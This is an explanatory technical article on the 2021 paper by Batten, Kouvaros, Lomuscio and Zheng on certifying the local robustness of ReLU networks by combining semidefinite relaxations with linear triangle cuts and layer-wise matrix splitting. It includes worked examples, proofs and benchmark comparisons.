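# Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues on semidefinite relaxations and linear cuts for neural network verification

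## What is being proved, and what did linear and semidefinite methods each miss?

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* is a paper by Ben Batten, Panagiotis Kouvaros, Alessio Lomuscio and Yang Zheng, of the Department of Computing at Imperial College London, presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2021. Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as it should, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. The property to be proved here is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image if it gives the same label to every image within a set distance ε of that one. Many accurate classifiers lack this property, and an attacker can flip their labels with changes too small for a person to notice. The paper's method combines two older ways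 of computing such proofs, one linear and one semidefinite, each with a weakness that the other lacks.

Lomuscio came to neural networks from the formal verification of multi-agent systems. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), he and Maganti translated a whole network exactly into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

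### The verification problem

Each neuron in these networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs x = ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). After the last ReLU layer, a final linear step produces a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

Fix an image x̄ that the network classifies correctly, and a radius ε. The inputs to consider are all those in which no pixel differs from x̄ by more than ε, that is, all inputs within ε in the maximum norm. For a rival class, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The verification problem is to find

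γ* = the minimum of the margin over all inputs x₀ with ‖x₀ − x̄‖∞ ≤ ε.

If γ* is positive for every rival class, the network is robust at that image. A digit classifier with ten classes therefore needs nine minimisations per image. The margin is linear in the last layer's outputs and the allowed inputs form a box, so the problem is hard only because of the equations x = ReLU(z), one per neuron, which make the feasible set non-convex.

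A complete method, such as Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding, settles every such query given enough time. Their encoding gives each neuron a binary variable δ and imposes x ≥ z, x ≤ z + Mδ, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ M(1 − δ), where M is a large constant. Setting δ = 0 forces x = z, and setting δ = 1 forces x = 0, so the solutions are exactly the true computations of the network. They tested it on a small controller that balances a pole on a cart, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They proved that when the pole leans right, the controller's output strongly favors pushing right for all positions and speeds within given ranges.

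Those 48 neurons already have 2⁴⁸ on-off patterns. Good solvers skip nearly all of them, but the problem is NP-complete. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that every exact verifier ultimately relies on exhaustive search.

An incomplete method avoids the search by solving an easier problem. It replaces the set of true computations with a larger convex set, called a relaxation, and minimises the margin over that set. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on γ*. If the bound is positive, it proves that γ* is positive too.

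A negative bound doesn't show whether the network is robust, because the relaxation's minimum may be at a false solution, a combination of neuron values that no input produces, and γ* may be positive or negative. Showing that a network is not robust requires an actual input with a negative margin. Researchers usually look for one with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves the input step by step to lower the margin while keeping it inside the box. An image stays undecided if the attack fails and the relaxation cannot prove robustness. The number of undecided images depends largely on the relaxation's tightness, meaning how close its bound is to γ*.

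### The triangle relaxation and its barrier

The standard linear relaxation comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It needs pre-activation bounds, numbers l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input, which interval arithmetic or a sharper method supplies beforehand. For a neuron with l < 0 < u, it replaces x = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

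- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The region they describe is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over that interval. A neuron is stable if the bounds show that it is always off (u ≤ 0) or always on (l ≥ 0). The graph is then a straight line segment, so the relaxation is exact.

Using a triangle for every neuron turns the verification problem into a linear program (LP), which solvers handle quickly. Ehlers used this LP inside a complete search. A satisfiability solver fixes some neurons as on or off, and the LP, with triangles for the rest, can rule out all settings of the remaining neurons at once. Others reduced the computation further by keeping only one upper and one lower line per neuron and passing these through the network layer by layer, a technique called bound propagation.

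By 2019 there were many such methods. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that, for ReLU networks, no method that relaxes each neuron separately can give tighter bounds than the LP that uses the triangle relaxation at every neuron and the best pre-activation bounds obtainable from such LPs. Solving the dual problem instead does not help, since under mild conditions it has the same optimum. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

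Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to test whether this mattered in practice, because the best bounds require separate LPs for every neuron. One of their networks, trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.1, the PGD attack succeeded on enough images to show that the true error was at least 15.86%, and a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit proved that it was at most 34.37%. A fast approximation to the triangle LP guaranteed an error of at most 71.34%. The best possible triangle LP lowered that bound to 61.59%, still 27 points above the solver's.

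The LP bound was much tighter for networks whose training had already penalised a loose bound. For one of these, at the same ε, the LP bound was 17.24% and the exact figure was 14.45%. So the barrier matters most for networks not trained for this kind of verification, which includes most networks in use.

The triangle relaxation is loose because it limits a neuron's output using only the sum z. It leaves out the separate values that make up z and the other neurons in the layer, which receive the same inputs. Two linear methods try to get past the barrier by putting some of that information back. kPoly, from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues' *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, relaxes small groups of neurons in a layer jointly, so that inequalities can link their outputs. OptC2V, from Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues' *The Convex Relaxation Barrier,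 Revisited* (2020), still relaxes one neuron at a time, but as a function of all the separate values that feed it rather than of z alone.

### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, had already taken a different route. Batten and colleagues call the result SDP-IP, after the interior-point method that solves it. It starts by rewriting the ReLU without any loss. The equation x = max(z, 0) holds exactly when

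x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x(x − z) = 0.

The product constraint forces x to equal either 0 or z, and the two inequalities ensure it is the larger. The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u are also equivalent to a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Every constraint is now linear or quadratic, but the problem is still non-convex and as hard to solve as before.

Next, we collect the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs in one vector v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are the products of all pairs of entries in v. Because the first entry of v is 1, the first row of P contains the values themselves. A term such as x² is a single entry of P, so every quadratic constraint becomes a linear constraint on P. The only remaining non-convex constraint is that P must have rank one, meaning that all its entries are products from a single vector.

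SDP-IP replaces that requirement with a weaker one, that P be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that minimises a linear function of a matrix under linear constraints and this eigenvalue condition. Every true computation of the network still satisfies the constraints, so the SDP's minimum is a safe lower bound. If the optimal P has rank one, the bound is exact.

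Brown and colleagues explain what goes wrong otherwise. A positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of several terms of the form vvᵀ, and the constraints apply only to the sum, so one term can violate x(x − z) = 0 in one direction if another violates it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The quadratic bounds on the hidden layers make the SDP relaxation much tighter, even though bounds on the input alone keep it finite. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the hidden-layer bounds, the certified error rose above 90%. With them, SDP-IP proved robustness for 82% of test digits on an adversarially trained network where a triangle LP with the same interval bounds proved none.

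The drawback is the size of P. That network has 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, so P has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries, and each image took about 25 minutes on average. The time interior-point methods need grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and the memory grows with the fourth, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, tried to reduce this computational burden with a first-order solver called SDP-FO. It works on the dual problem, which attaches a non-negative multiplier to each inequality. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the solver improves them in small gradient-like steps. If the dual matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the solver shifts the matrix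 by that amount, which makes the bound somewhat worse.

SDP-FO doesn't need to store the matrix, because it only uses products of the matrix with vectors, which it can compute with forward and backward passes through the network. Its memory use therefore grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and a user can stop the solver at any time and still have a sound bound. But SDP-FO approaches the same optimum as SDP-IP, because Dathathri and colleagues changed the solver and not the relaxation, so any looseness in the relaxation remains.

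### Two small networks

That looseness is easiest to see on a single neuron, by finding the largest output x that SDP-IP allows when the input z lies between l and u. The matrix has three rows, for 1, z and x. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between arrows, so this one can be drawn as an arrow e of length one for the number 1, and arrows for z and x whose projections on e are the values z and x. The constraint x(x − z) = 0 makes the x arrow perpendicular to the difference between the x and z arrows. This puts the tip of the x arrow on a sphere that has the z arrow as a diameter.

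The largest projection on e that such an arrow can have is half of z plus half the length of the z arrow. The quadratic bound caps the square of that length at (l + u)z − lu. So SDP-IP allows outputs up to

(z + √((l + u)z − lu)) / 2.

Take l = −4, u = 0 and z = −1. The expression under the root is (−4)(−1) − 0 = 4, and the limit is (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. Yet this neuron is never active. Its true output is 0, and the triangle relaxation gives exactly 0. The matrix behind the false value is

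| | 1 | z | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **z** | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| **x** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 4.5, so it is positive semidefinite, and its entries for x² and zx are equal, as the ReLU constraint requires. It is also an example of the cancellation that Brown and colleagues describe. It is the sum of vvᵀ for v = (1, −1, 0.5) and v = (0, √3, √3/2), and the product x(x − z) is 0.75 for the first vector and −0.75 for the second.

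The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The SDP-IP limit equals the true output at z = l and z = u and follows a concave curve between those points, while the triangle's upper side is the straight line between them. So for one neuron whose input is a single bounded variable, SDP-IP is never tighter than the triangle, and the two agree only when l = −u or the interval is a single point. Batten and colleagues emphasize stable neurons, where the triangle is exact and SDP-IP is not.

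The ranking reverses for two neurons with shared inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues use the pair ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b). With a and b in [−1, 1], the sum of the two outputs is 2a when both neurons are on, and a + b or a − b when only one is. None of these can exceed 2, so the true maximum of the sum is 2.

In the triangle LP, each neuron's input z lies in [−2, 2], so the slanted inequality for its output x is x ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the inequalities for the two neurons bounds the sum of their outputs by a + 2. The LP reaches 3 at a = 1, b = 0, where each output is 1.5 instead of the true value of 1.

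For SDP-IP, in the arrow picture, the sum is at most a plus half the combined length of the arrows a + b and a − b. By the parallelogram law, the squares of those two lengths add up to twice the squared length of a plus twice that of b, which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. Since a is at most 1, the bound is 1 + √2, about 2.41. SDP-IP attains it at a = 1 and b = 0, with the entry for b² equal to 1 instead of 0.

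Part of the improvement from 3 to 2.41 would appear with a single neuron. To push an output to 1.5, the LP in effect averages over a + b = 2 and a + b = −2. But a + b can equal −2 only when a is −1, and here a is 1. The triangle involves only the sum, so it cannot rule out this mixture. The matrix P has separate entries for a and b, and at a = 1 the bound a² ≤ 1 makes the a arrow coincide with e. The a + b arrow then has length at most √2, which limits that neuron's output to (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21.

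The rest comes from treating the two neurons jointly. If each neuron had its own matrix, and the two matrices shared only the values of a and b, the bound on the sum would be 3√3/2, about 2.60. The entry for ab could be 1/2 in one matrix and −1/2 in the other, which would lengthen both the a + b arrow and the a − b arrow. A single matrix P has only one entry for ab, so it can't lengthen both this way.

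The SDP bound's advantage over the LP bound grows with the number of inputs and neurons. For a layer with d inputs, m neurons and random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the LP bound on the sum of outputs is at least md/2, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

Small differences like these decide whether a verification query succeeds. Suppose the margin is 2.5 minus the sum of the pair's outputs. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust. SDP-IP proves this with a bound of about 0.09, but the LP's bound of −0.5 is inconclusive. If the margin is instead 0.25 minus the inactive neuron's output, the LP gives the exact minimum of 0.25 and proves robustness, while SDP-IP gives −0.25 and does not. Salman and colleagues had already noted that either relaxation can be tighter, depending on the network.

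The linear methods kPoly and OptC2V are both exact on the pair, while SDP-IP's bound is still 0.41 too high. The joint inequality in kPoly limits the sum of the outputs to 1 + a, which is at most 2. OptC2V limits one output to 1 + b and the other to 1 − b, which also add up to 2. Adding the triangle's slanted inequality to SDP-IP would not close the gap, because both outputs in the semidefinite solution are about 1.21, well under the triangle's limit of 1.5. On the inactive neuron, though, the same inequality would remove the false output entirely.

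## How does the 2021 method combine linear cuts with smaller matrices?

Batten and colleagues add the triangle's slanted inequality to SDP-IP for every neuron, which tightens the bound. They then delete neurons that are always off and replace the one large matrix with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, which shrinks the problem without changing the bound. The resulting method is LayerSDP. A variant, FastSDP, is faster but gives a somewhat looser bound.

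### The cut in matrix form

Write P[x] for the first-row entry of P that holds a neuron's output x, and P[xy] for the entry that holds the product of x and y. P[z] stands for the neuron's input z, computed from the first-row entries for the previous layer's outputs. With pre-activation bounds l and u, the cut is

P[x] ≤ k(P[z] − l) + ReLU(l), where k = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(l)) / (u − l).

The number k is the slope of the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph between l and u. What the cut does depends on the signs of the bounds:

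- If l < 0 < u, then k = u/(u − l), and the cut is the slanted side of the triangle.
- If u ≤ 0, then k = 0, and the cut is P[x] ≤ 0. SDP-IP already has P[x] ≥ 0, so P[x] = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then k = 1, and the cut is P[x] ≤ P[z]. SDP-IP already has P[x] ≥ P[z], so the two are equal.

Each neuron adds one linear inequality that involves only the first row of P. For a neuron with a single input variable between −4 and 1, SDP-IP allows outputs up to 1 at z = 0, and the cut lowers this limit to 0.8.

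Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for the same pre-activation bounds, the new bound is at least as high as both the SDP-IP bound and the triangle LP bound, and never higher than the exact minimum γ*. Two of these claims follow directly. Every true computation of the network satisfies the cuts, so adding them keeps the bound at or below γ*. Adding constraints to a minimisation problem also cannot lower its minimum, so the new bound is at least as high as SDP-IP's.

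The comparison with the LP uses the first row of any matrix P that satisfies the new constraints. This row contains one number for each input and each neuron, which gives the values of all the LP's variables. The margin depends only on these numbers, so it has the same value in both problems. The numbers also satisfy the constraints for all three sides of the triangle, because the SDP now imposes each of them on the first row.

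The last constraint to check is the box around the image. For an input pixel x between l and u, the SDP requires P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu. Since P is positive semidefinite and its top-left entry is 1, P[x²] is at least the square of P[x]. Together these give (P[x] − l)(P[x] − u) ≤ 0, so P[x] lies between l and u. Every feasible matrix therefore gives a feasible LP point with the same margin, so the SDP's minimum can't be below the LP's. This argument fails for SDP-IP alone because the first row of its matrix can violate the slanted side.

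The new bound can also be better than both of the old ones. One example is a network that combines the pair ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b) from the previous section with the inactive neuron, whose separate input lies between −4 and 0. The margin is 2.75 minus the sum of the three outputs, and its true minimum is 0.75. The LP overestimates the pair's total output by 1 and gives a bound of −0.25. SDP-IP overestimates the pair's total output by 0.41 and the inactive neuron's output by 0.5, and gives −0.16. With the cuts, only the error of 0.41 remains, so the bound is 0.34, which proves robustness where both older methods fail.

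Batten and colleagues note that one could add the stronger linear inequalities of kPoly and OptC2V to the SDP in the same way. Those inequalities would remove the remaining error in this example, but the 2021 method uses only the ones from the triangle relaxation.

### Deleting inactive neurons

For a given image, the pre-activation bounds often show that many neurons are stable, especially when ε is small. Proposition 2 states that deleting the row and column of every inactive neuron from P leaves the optimum unchanged.

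The cut gives P[x] = 0 for such a neuron. Its output has a lower bound of 0, so the quadratic bound on the output becomes P[x²] ≤ 0. In a positive semidefinite matrix, the square of any entry is at most the product of the two diagonal entries in its row and column. A zero on the diagonal therefore makes the whole row and column zero, and the neuron contributes nothing to later layers.

The last hidden layer has no quadratic bound in this formulation, so P[x²] can stay positive there. This doesn't affect the margin, because the margin uses only P[x] and no other neuron's constraints involve x. Conversely, adding back a row and column of zeros turns a solution of the smaller problem into a solution of the larger one, since x = 0 satisfies every constraint on a neuron whose input never exceeds 0.

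This step depends less on the cuts than the paper's presentation suggests. In every hidden layer but the last, an inactive neuron's output has upper and lower bounds of 0, so SDP-IP's quadratic constraint already reduces to P[x²] ≤ 0. Batten and colleagues also point out that one could remove the inactive neurons before running SDP-IP. Neither Raghunathan and colleagues nor Dathathri and colleagues did so.

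Strictly active neurons stay in the matrix because later layers depend on their values. For these neurons, the cut makes P[x] equal to P[z], but it doesn't make the products exact, because P[x²] can still be smaller than P[z²].

### One matrix for each pair of layers

After pruning, P still covers the whole network, but the linear constraints use only some of its entries. Each neuron's constraints involve only its output, the outputs of the previous layer, and the constant 1. The product of a neuron's output in the first hidden layer and one in the third appears in neither the linear constraints nor the margin, so it affects only whether P is positive semidefinite.

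LayerSDP leaves such products out. Let x₀ be the vector of inputs and x₁, …, x_L the output vectors of the L hidden layers. For each i from 0 to L − 1, the method uses a matrix Pᵢ whose rows stand for 1, the entries of xᵢ and the entries of xᵢ₊₁. Each Pᵢ must be positive semidefinite and satisfy the linear constraints for its two layers. Pᵢ and Pᵢ₊₁ both contain the values of layer i + 1 and the products of its neurons with one another, and further equations make the two matrices agree on these entries.

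By Proposition 3, this split gives the same optimum as using one matrix. Half of the proof is simple. For any feasible P, the rows and columns for each pair of neighbouring layers form a positive semidefinite block, and these blocks agree where they overlap.

The other half starts from small matrices that agree and has to fill in the missing products so that the full matrix is positive semidefinite. Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, give a small example of this kind of problem:

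| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ? |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ? | 1 | 2 |

The upper-left and lower-right 2×2 blocks are both positive semidefinite, and they share the entry 0.5. In this example, the full matrix is positive semidefinite only if the missing entry is 2. Setting it to 0 gives a matrix with a negative eigenvalue.

The arrow picture from the previous section shows why a completion always exists for a chain of layers. P₀ is a table of dot products between arrows for 1, x₀ and x₁, and P₁ is the same kind of table for 1, x₁ and x₂. The two tables have the same entries for 1 and x₁, so the shared arrows have the same lengths and angles in both sets. We can therefore rotate the second set, in a space with enough dimensions, until its shared arrows lie exactly on those of the first. The dot products between the arrows for x₀ and x₂ then fill in the missing entries. Attaching P₂, P₃ and the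 rest in the same way gives a single table of dot products, which is positive semidefinite. The linear constraints and the margin involve only entries that were already there, so the completion doesn't affect them.

Batten and colleagues prove the result by citing a more general theorem about chordal graphs from Zheng's doctoral thesis on sparsity in control problems. The graph here has a point for each layer, and two points are joined if some constraint involves both layers. A graph is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a shortcut, meaning a line between two points that are not next to each other on the loop. If the graph is chordal and the block for each maximal group of mutually joined points is positive semidefinite, the theorem guarantees that the missing entries can be filled in. A chain has no loops, so it is chordal. The constant 1 adds a point joined to every layer,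 which creates loops, but any loop of four or more points passes through that point and so has a shortcut.

The theorem fails without shortcuts. For example, four arrows of length one in a ring might be required to have dot products of 1 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth, and −1 between the fourth and first. Each requirement can be met by itself, but all four can't be met together, because the first three make all the arrows identical and the last makes the fourth the opposite of the first.

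A verification problem can contain such a ring if its specification multiplies the network's inputs by its outputs, which the classification margin does not do. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, studied DeepSDP, a related semidefinite method that allows these products, and proved that it also has a lossless split. They also showed that new constraints between adjacent layers leave that split intact. LayerSDP's cuts leave its split intact too, because they link each layer only to the one before. The cuts and the split are therefore independent, and Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio note in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* that without the cuts the layered problem is equivalent to SDP-IP.

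### How much smaller are the matrices?

One of the benchmark networks in the 2021 paper is the 6×100 network for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It has five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Lan and colleagues explain that the first number in the name is one more than the number of hidden layers. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the network in its benchmarks with 510 neurons, which are the 500 hidden neurons and ten outputs.

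Before pruning, the single matrix has 1 + 784 + 500 = 1,285 rows. The split replaces it with one matrix of 1 + 784 + 100 = 885 rows for the inputs and the first hidden layer, and four of 1 + 100 + 100 = 201 rows for the later pairs of layers. The number of distinct entries falls from about 826,000 to 473,000, of which 392,000 are in the first matrix. If the work for each matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows, as it does for an eigenvalue decomposition, the total work falls by a factor of about 2.9, and the first matrix accounts for 96% of the remainder.

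So the input layer still dominates the matrix size. Pruning doesn't help much, because it removes hidden neurons, not pixels. Even if every neuron in the first hidden layer were inactive, the first matrix would still have 785 rows. The split saves more on networks with many wide hidden layers and fewer inputs. On a network with only one hidden layer, the split changes nothing, because P₀ is already the whole matrix.

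The smaller matrices also add constraints. Two neighbouring matrices that share a layer of 100 neurons must contain the same 100 values and the same 5,050 pairwise products, including squares, which adds 5,150 equations. Four hidden layers are shared, so the total is 20,600. The rest of the problem has only about 3,200 linear constraints: four for each hidden neuron, plus the quadratic bounds on the inputs and the first four hidden layers.

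These equations can add more computation time than the smaller matrices save. Zheng and colleagues estimate that one iteration of a standard interior-point method takes time on the order of n³m + n²m² + m³, where n is the side of the matrix and m the number of equality constraints. Pruning reduces m considerably, because the number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons. If half the neurons in a shared layer are inactive, pruning leaves 1,325 equations out of 5,150.

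Merging layers also reduces the number of equations. The theorem still applies if one matrix covers three or more consecutive layers, so the bound stays the same. In the 6×100 network, one could keep the first matrix and put all five hidden layers into a second one of side 501. The two matrices then share only the first hidden layer, and the sum of the cubed sides rises by just 13%. To choose which layers to merge, Batten and colleagues used a routine from SparseCoLO, a software package that balances matrix sizes against the number of equations.

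| Version, for 6×100 before pruning | Sides of the matrices | Agreement equations |
|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 1,285 | 0 |
| One matrix per pair of layers | 885 and four of 201 | 20,600 |
| Hidden layers merged | 885 and 501 | 5,150 |
| FastSDP | 885 and four of 201 | 400 |

The first three versions have the same optimum.

### FastSDP

FastSDP keeps only the equations for the neurons' values, so in the 6×100 network, neighbouring matrices must agree on the 100 values of a shared layer but not on the 5,050 products. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a general method, which others had used for power networks, to get a relaxation that needs less computation but is still valid.

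The paper proves that FastSDP's bound lies between the triangle LP's and LayerSDP's. The argument for the LP is the same as before. The matrices agree on every neuron's value, so their first rows combine into one LP point, and the cuts ensure that this point satisfies the triangle inequalities. The paper has no such result for SDP-IP.

A positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of terms vvᵀ, so a relaxed solution is in effect an average over several candidate computations. The first row holds the average value of each neuron. The products show how far each neuron varies around its average, and which neurons rise and fall together. FastSDP carries the averages from one matrix to the next but loses the variation, which can be different in the next matrix as long as it satisfies that matrix's constraints.

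A small network shows the loss. Its input a lies between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer has two identical neurons, p = ReLU(a + 1) and q = ReLU(a + 1), and the second has one neuron, r = ReLU(p − q). Since p and q are always equal, r is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats p and q as independent and puts p − q between −2 and 2. With that range, the triangle relaxation allows r to be as large as 1 when p = q, so the LP's upper bound on r is 1.

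In SDP-IP and LayerSDP, the largest possible r is half the value of p − q plus half the length of its arrow. The arrows for p and q both depend on the same arrow for a, whose length is at most 1. When p and q have equal values, this shared dependence limits the arrow for p − q to a length of 1, so the bound on r is 0.5. SDP-IP also allows unequal values, but they don't raise the bound.

FastSDP's second matrix has to match the first only in the values of p and q, for instance p = q = 1. The first matrix would require the product pq to be at least 7/8, but the second allows it to be 0, with p² = q² = 2. The squared length of p − q is then 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, so the length is 2 and r reaches 1. FastSDP is no better than the LP on this network and clearly worse than SDP-IP. On a single inactive neuron, the cut makes FastSDP exact while SDP-IP is not, so neither method is always tighter.

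## How tight and how fast is the method, and did later tests agree?

Batten and colleagues tested LayerSDP and FastSDP on eight fully connected MNIST networks. They trained one themselves, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Three came from Raghunathan and colleagues: MLP-LP and MLP-SDP, which have one hidden layer each, and MLP-Adv, which has several. The other four, 6×100, 9×100, 6×200 and 9×200, came from the kPoly paper and have five or eight hidden layers. For each network, Batten and colleagues used the first 100 test images, excluding any it misclassified. They used a PGD attack to find an upper limit on the share of images that any method could prove robust.

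The table gives verified accuracy in percent on seven of these networks. The radius ε is 0.1 for the three MLP networks, 0.026 for 6×100 and 9×100, and 0.015 for 6×200 and 9×200.

| Network | Attack limit | LayerSDP | FastSDP | SDP-IP | SDP-FO | LP | kPoly | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94 | 91 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 65 | – | – |
| MLP-LP | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 79 | – | – |
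| MLP-SDP | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 64 | 35 | – | – |
| 6×100 | 91 | 75 | 24 | – | 0 | 21 | 44.1 | 42.9 |
| 9×100 | 86 | 35 | 18 | – | 0 | 18 | 36.9 | 38.4 |
| 6×200 | 96 | 92 | 33 | – | 0 | 30 | 57.4 | 60.1 |
| 9×200 | 91 | 42 | 27 | – | 0 | 27 | 50.6 | 52.8 |

MLP-LP and MLP-SDP each have a single hidden layer, so there is only one matrix, and FastSDP and LayerSDP are the same method. On both networks, LayerSDP verified every image that the attack failed to break.

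Batten and colleagues copied the figures for kPoly and OptC2V from earlier papers, which used the first 1,000 test images, while LayerSDP's figures are for the first 100. On the larger sample, the attack by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues left at most 84.2%, 82.0%, 90.1% and 91.1% of the images provable on the four deep networks, in the order of the table. The first 100 images therefore seem a little easier on three of the four, but that difference is too small to explain LayerSDP's lead of about 31 points on 6×100 and 6×200. On 9×100, LayerSDP is 3.4 points behind OptC2V, which is within the sampling error of about 5 points for 100 images. On 9×200 it is nearly 11 points behind, and that gap is probably real, since the attack limits for that network are the same on both samples.

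Depth weakens LayerSDP much more than width does. It left 16 images undecided on 6×100 and 4 on 6×200, but 51 on 9×100 and 49 on 9×200. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) had found the same pattern for the original relaxation, which was generally exact over one layer and loose over several. He solved 1,000 instances of a related problem for each setting and counted a solution as exact if the matrix's largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

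### Where the gain comes from

FastSDP is LayerSDP without the agreement equations for products. On the four deep networks, it was 0 to 3 points above the LP. So nearly all of LayerSDP's gain over the LP there depends on carrying the products from layer to layer, and semidefinite matrices that each cover two layers add almost nothing without those equations.

The contribution of the cuts is harder to judge. Without them, LayerSDP has the same optimum as SDP-IP, so SDP-IP's accuracy on the deep networks would show how much they add, but Batten and colleagues didn't measure it. They did run both methods on their own 64×2 network, at radii from 0.01 to 0.05, and LayerSDP proved more images robust than either SDP-IP or the LP. SDP-IP proved fewer than the LP at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, so the weakness the cuts repair does occur in trained networks.

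The comparison with SDP-IP on the three MLP networks is less direct, because the SDP-IP figures come from the 2018 paper. In that paper, Raghunathan and colleagues reported attack limits of 91%, 82% and 85% for MLP-Adv, MLP-LP and MLP-SDP, while the 2021 paper reported 94%, 80% and 84%. The differences go in both directions, which suggests that the two papers used different images.

The two papers also used different pre-activation bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which passes only a numerical range from layer to layer. Batten and colleagues used symbolic interval propagation, which passes linear expressions in the inputs, so terms can cancel. For the identical neurons p and q in the previous section, the symbolic method gives exactly 0 for p − q.

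Better bounds change the results of every relaxation. On MLP-Adv, the LP proved none of the images in 2018 and 65% in 2021. On MLP-SDP it went from 3% to 35%. Lan and colleagues give LayerSDP's verified accuracy, in percent, with both kinds of bounds:

| Network | Interval bounds | Symbolic bounds |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 80 | 91 |
| MLP-LP | 80 | 80 |
| MLP-SDP | 80 | 84 |
| 6×100 | 60 | 75 |
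| 9×100 | 22 | 35 |

With interval bounds, LayerSDP does no better on the three MLP networks than the published SDP-IP figures of 82%, 80% and 80%. Its apparent lead over SDP-IP in the 2021 table may therefore come entirely from the bounds. Results from Dathathri and colleagues also support this. When they replaced interval bounds with tighter ones from CROWN, a bound propagation method, SDP-FO came very close to the attack limit on three networks, including MLP-Adv, without any cuts.

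With the weaker bounds, LayerSDP still scores well above kPoly and OptC2V on 6×100, at 60%, but clearly below them on 9×100.

### How much faster is it than SDP-IP?

The abstract of the 2021 paper describes the new relaxation as an order of magnitude faster than previous SDP methods. The next table gives the paper's times in seconds per image. Its last three columns give SDP-IP's time divided by LayerSDP's, from the 2021 paper and two later timings.

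| Network | LayerSDP | FastSDP | SDP-IP | SDP-FO | Ratio, 2021 | Ratio, 2022 | Ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 160 | 81 | 3,974 | 811 | 25 | 5.6 | – |
| MLP-LP | 12 | 12 | 2,453 | 43 | 203 | 350 | – |
| MLP-SDP | 3,392 | 3,392 | 17,726 | 153 | 5.2 | 9.9 | – |
| 6×100 | 545 | 31 | 2,456 | – | 4.5 | 3.6 | – |
| 9×100 | 470 | 39 | 2,386 | – | 5.1 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 6×200 | 2,133 | 89 | 16,030 | – | 7.5 | – | – |
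| 9×200 | 1,874 | 131 | 19,698 | – | 10.5 | – | 54 |

In the 2021 figures, the speed-up is at least tenfold on three of the seven networks, and the median is 7.5. "An order of magnitude" fairly describes the geometric mean, which is about 12 but drops to about 8 without MLP-LP. On the 64×2 network, the paper reports a speed-up of two orders of magnitude.

The split into smaller matrices can't explain the factor of 203 on MLP-LP, because that network has only one hidden layer. Most of it presumably comes from deleting inactive neurons. The training method for MLP-LP penalised a loose LP bound, which tends to make many neurons stable.

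For these times, Batten and colleagues counted only the time reported by MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, and not the time needed to compute the bounds or prepare the problem. They also timed SDP-IP on only three images per network.

The claim does not hold against SDP-FO on every network. LayerSDP was 5 times faster on MLP-Adv and 3.6 times faster on MLP-LP. On MLP-SDP it was 22 times slower, but it verified 84% of the images, compared with 64% for SDP-FO. SDP-FO ran on a different computer with half the memory, and Batten and colleagues found that SDP-FO's results depended strongly on its settings.

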